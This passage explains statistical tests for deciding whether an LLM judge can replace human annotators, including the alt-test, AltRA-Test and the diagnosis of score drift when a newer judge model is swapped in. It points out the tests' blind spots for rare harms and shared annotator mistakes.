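where *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Suppose that on 100 items the LLM does better on 10, the annotator does better on 15, and they tie on 75. Then L = 0.85, H = 0.90 and *s* is about 0.5. With the allowance for experts, t = −3 and the LLM wins (p = 0.002). With the allowance for crowd workers, t = −1 and it doesn't (p = 0.16). The LLM can therefore pass more easily against experts, because replacing them saves more money. A safety team may prefer a smaller allowance, since a missed danger can cost far more than an expert's time.

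The test assumes that the annotators' collective labels are a good substitute for the truth, so an LLM scores higher when it shares their mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that an LLM which always predicts the majority vote gets the highest possible score. They also warn that weak annotators make the test easier to pass, and advise researchers to report how well the annotators agree. Reporting agreement does not help when the annotators make the same mistakes.

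The test can also pass an LLM that misses every rare harm. If three annotators agree on everything and call 5 of 100 outputs unsafe, an LLM that calls every output safe ties with them on 95 items and loses on 5. With the crowd-worker allowance, t is about −2.3, so the LLM passes against all three annotators even after the correction for multiple tests, although it caught none of the unsafe outputs. Something similar happened in a dataset of summaries, where people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores passed on consistency, while models that used more of the scale did much worse. Safety teams should use the version of the test from Calderon and colleagues that gives more weight to items with rare labels.

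They also advise testing an LLM separately in each domain, and the same reasoning applies to each new generation of models.

The original test needs the same annotators to label a common set of items, which many projects can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and measures how agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%, so with a panel of the standard size, agreement of 0.60 on a kappa-like scale could fall to 0.56. The test often needs only about 100 items.

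Across 20 datasets, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%), though choosing the method after seeing the results inflates this figure. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The hate-speech labels that Röttger and colleagues collected with a short definition had a kappa of 0.15, which would be below that threshold. The new test has the same weakness as the old one when annotators share mistakes.

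### When the judge itself is replaced

A team may also switch to a newer judge, which changes the measurements even if the outputs and the human standard stay the same. Zhang and Yang distinguish three problems this can cause. The new judge may be uniformly stricter or more lenient, which the team can correct by adjusting the scores. It may rank outputs differently, in which case the team has to rescore the old ones. Or it may stop distinguishing between outputs, in which case the team should not use it.

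When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge, it wrote a different, relevant explanation for each research proposal but gave 93% of them the same score. Using the new judge to choose the top 30% of proposals changed 59% of the selection. A team that looked only at the average score would have seen a modest shift towards leniency.

Zhang and Yang found that about 200 calls to the judges, on a fixed anchor set, were enough to classify the problem in their tests. They set their thresholds after seeing some of the data, but the thresholds then gave sensible diagnoses for two more pairs of judges. The judges scored research proposals, and the Mistral problem did not appear when the same pair scored code reviews. A safety team would therefore need anchors made from the kind of outputs it evaluates.
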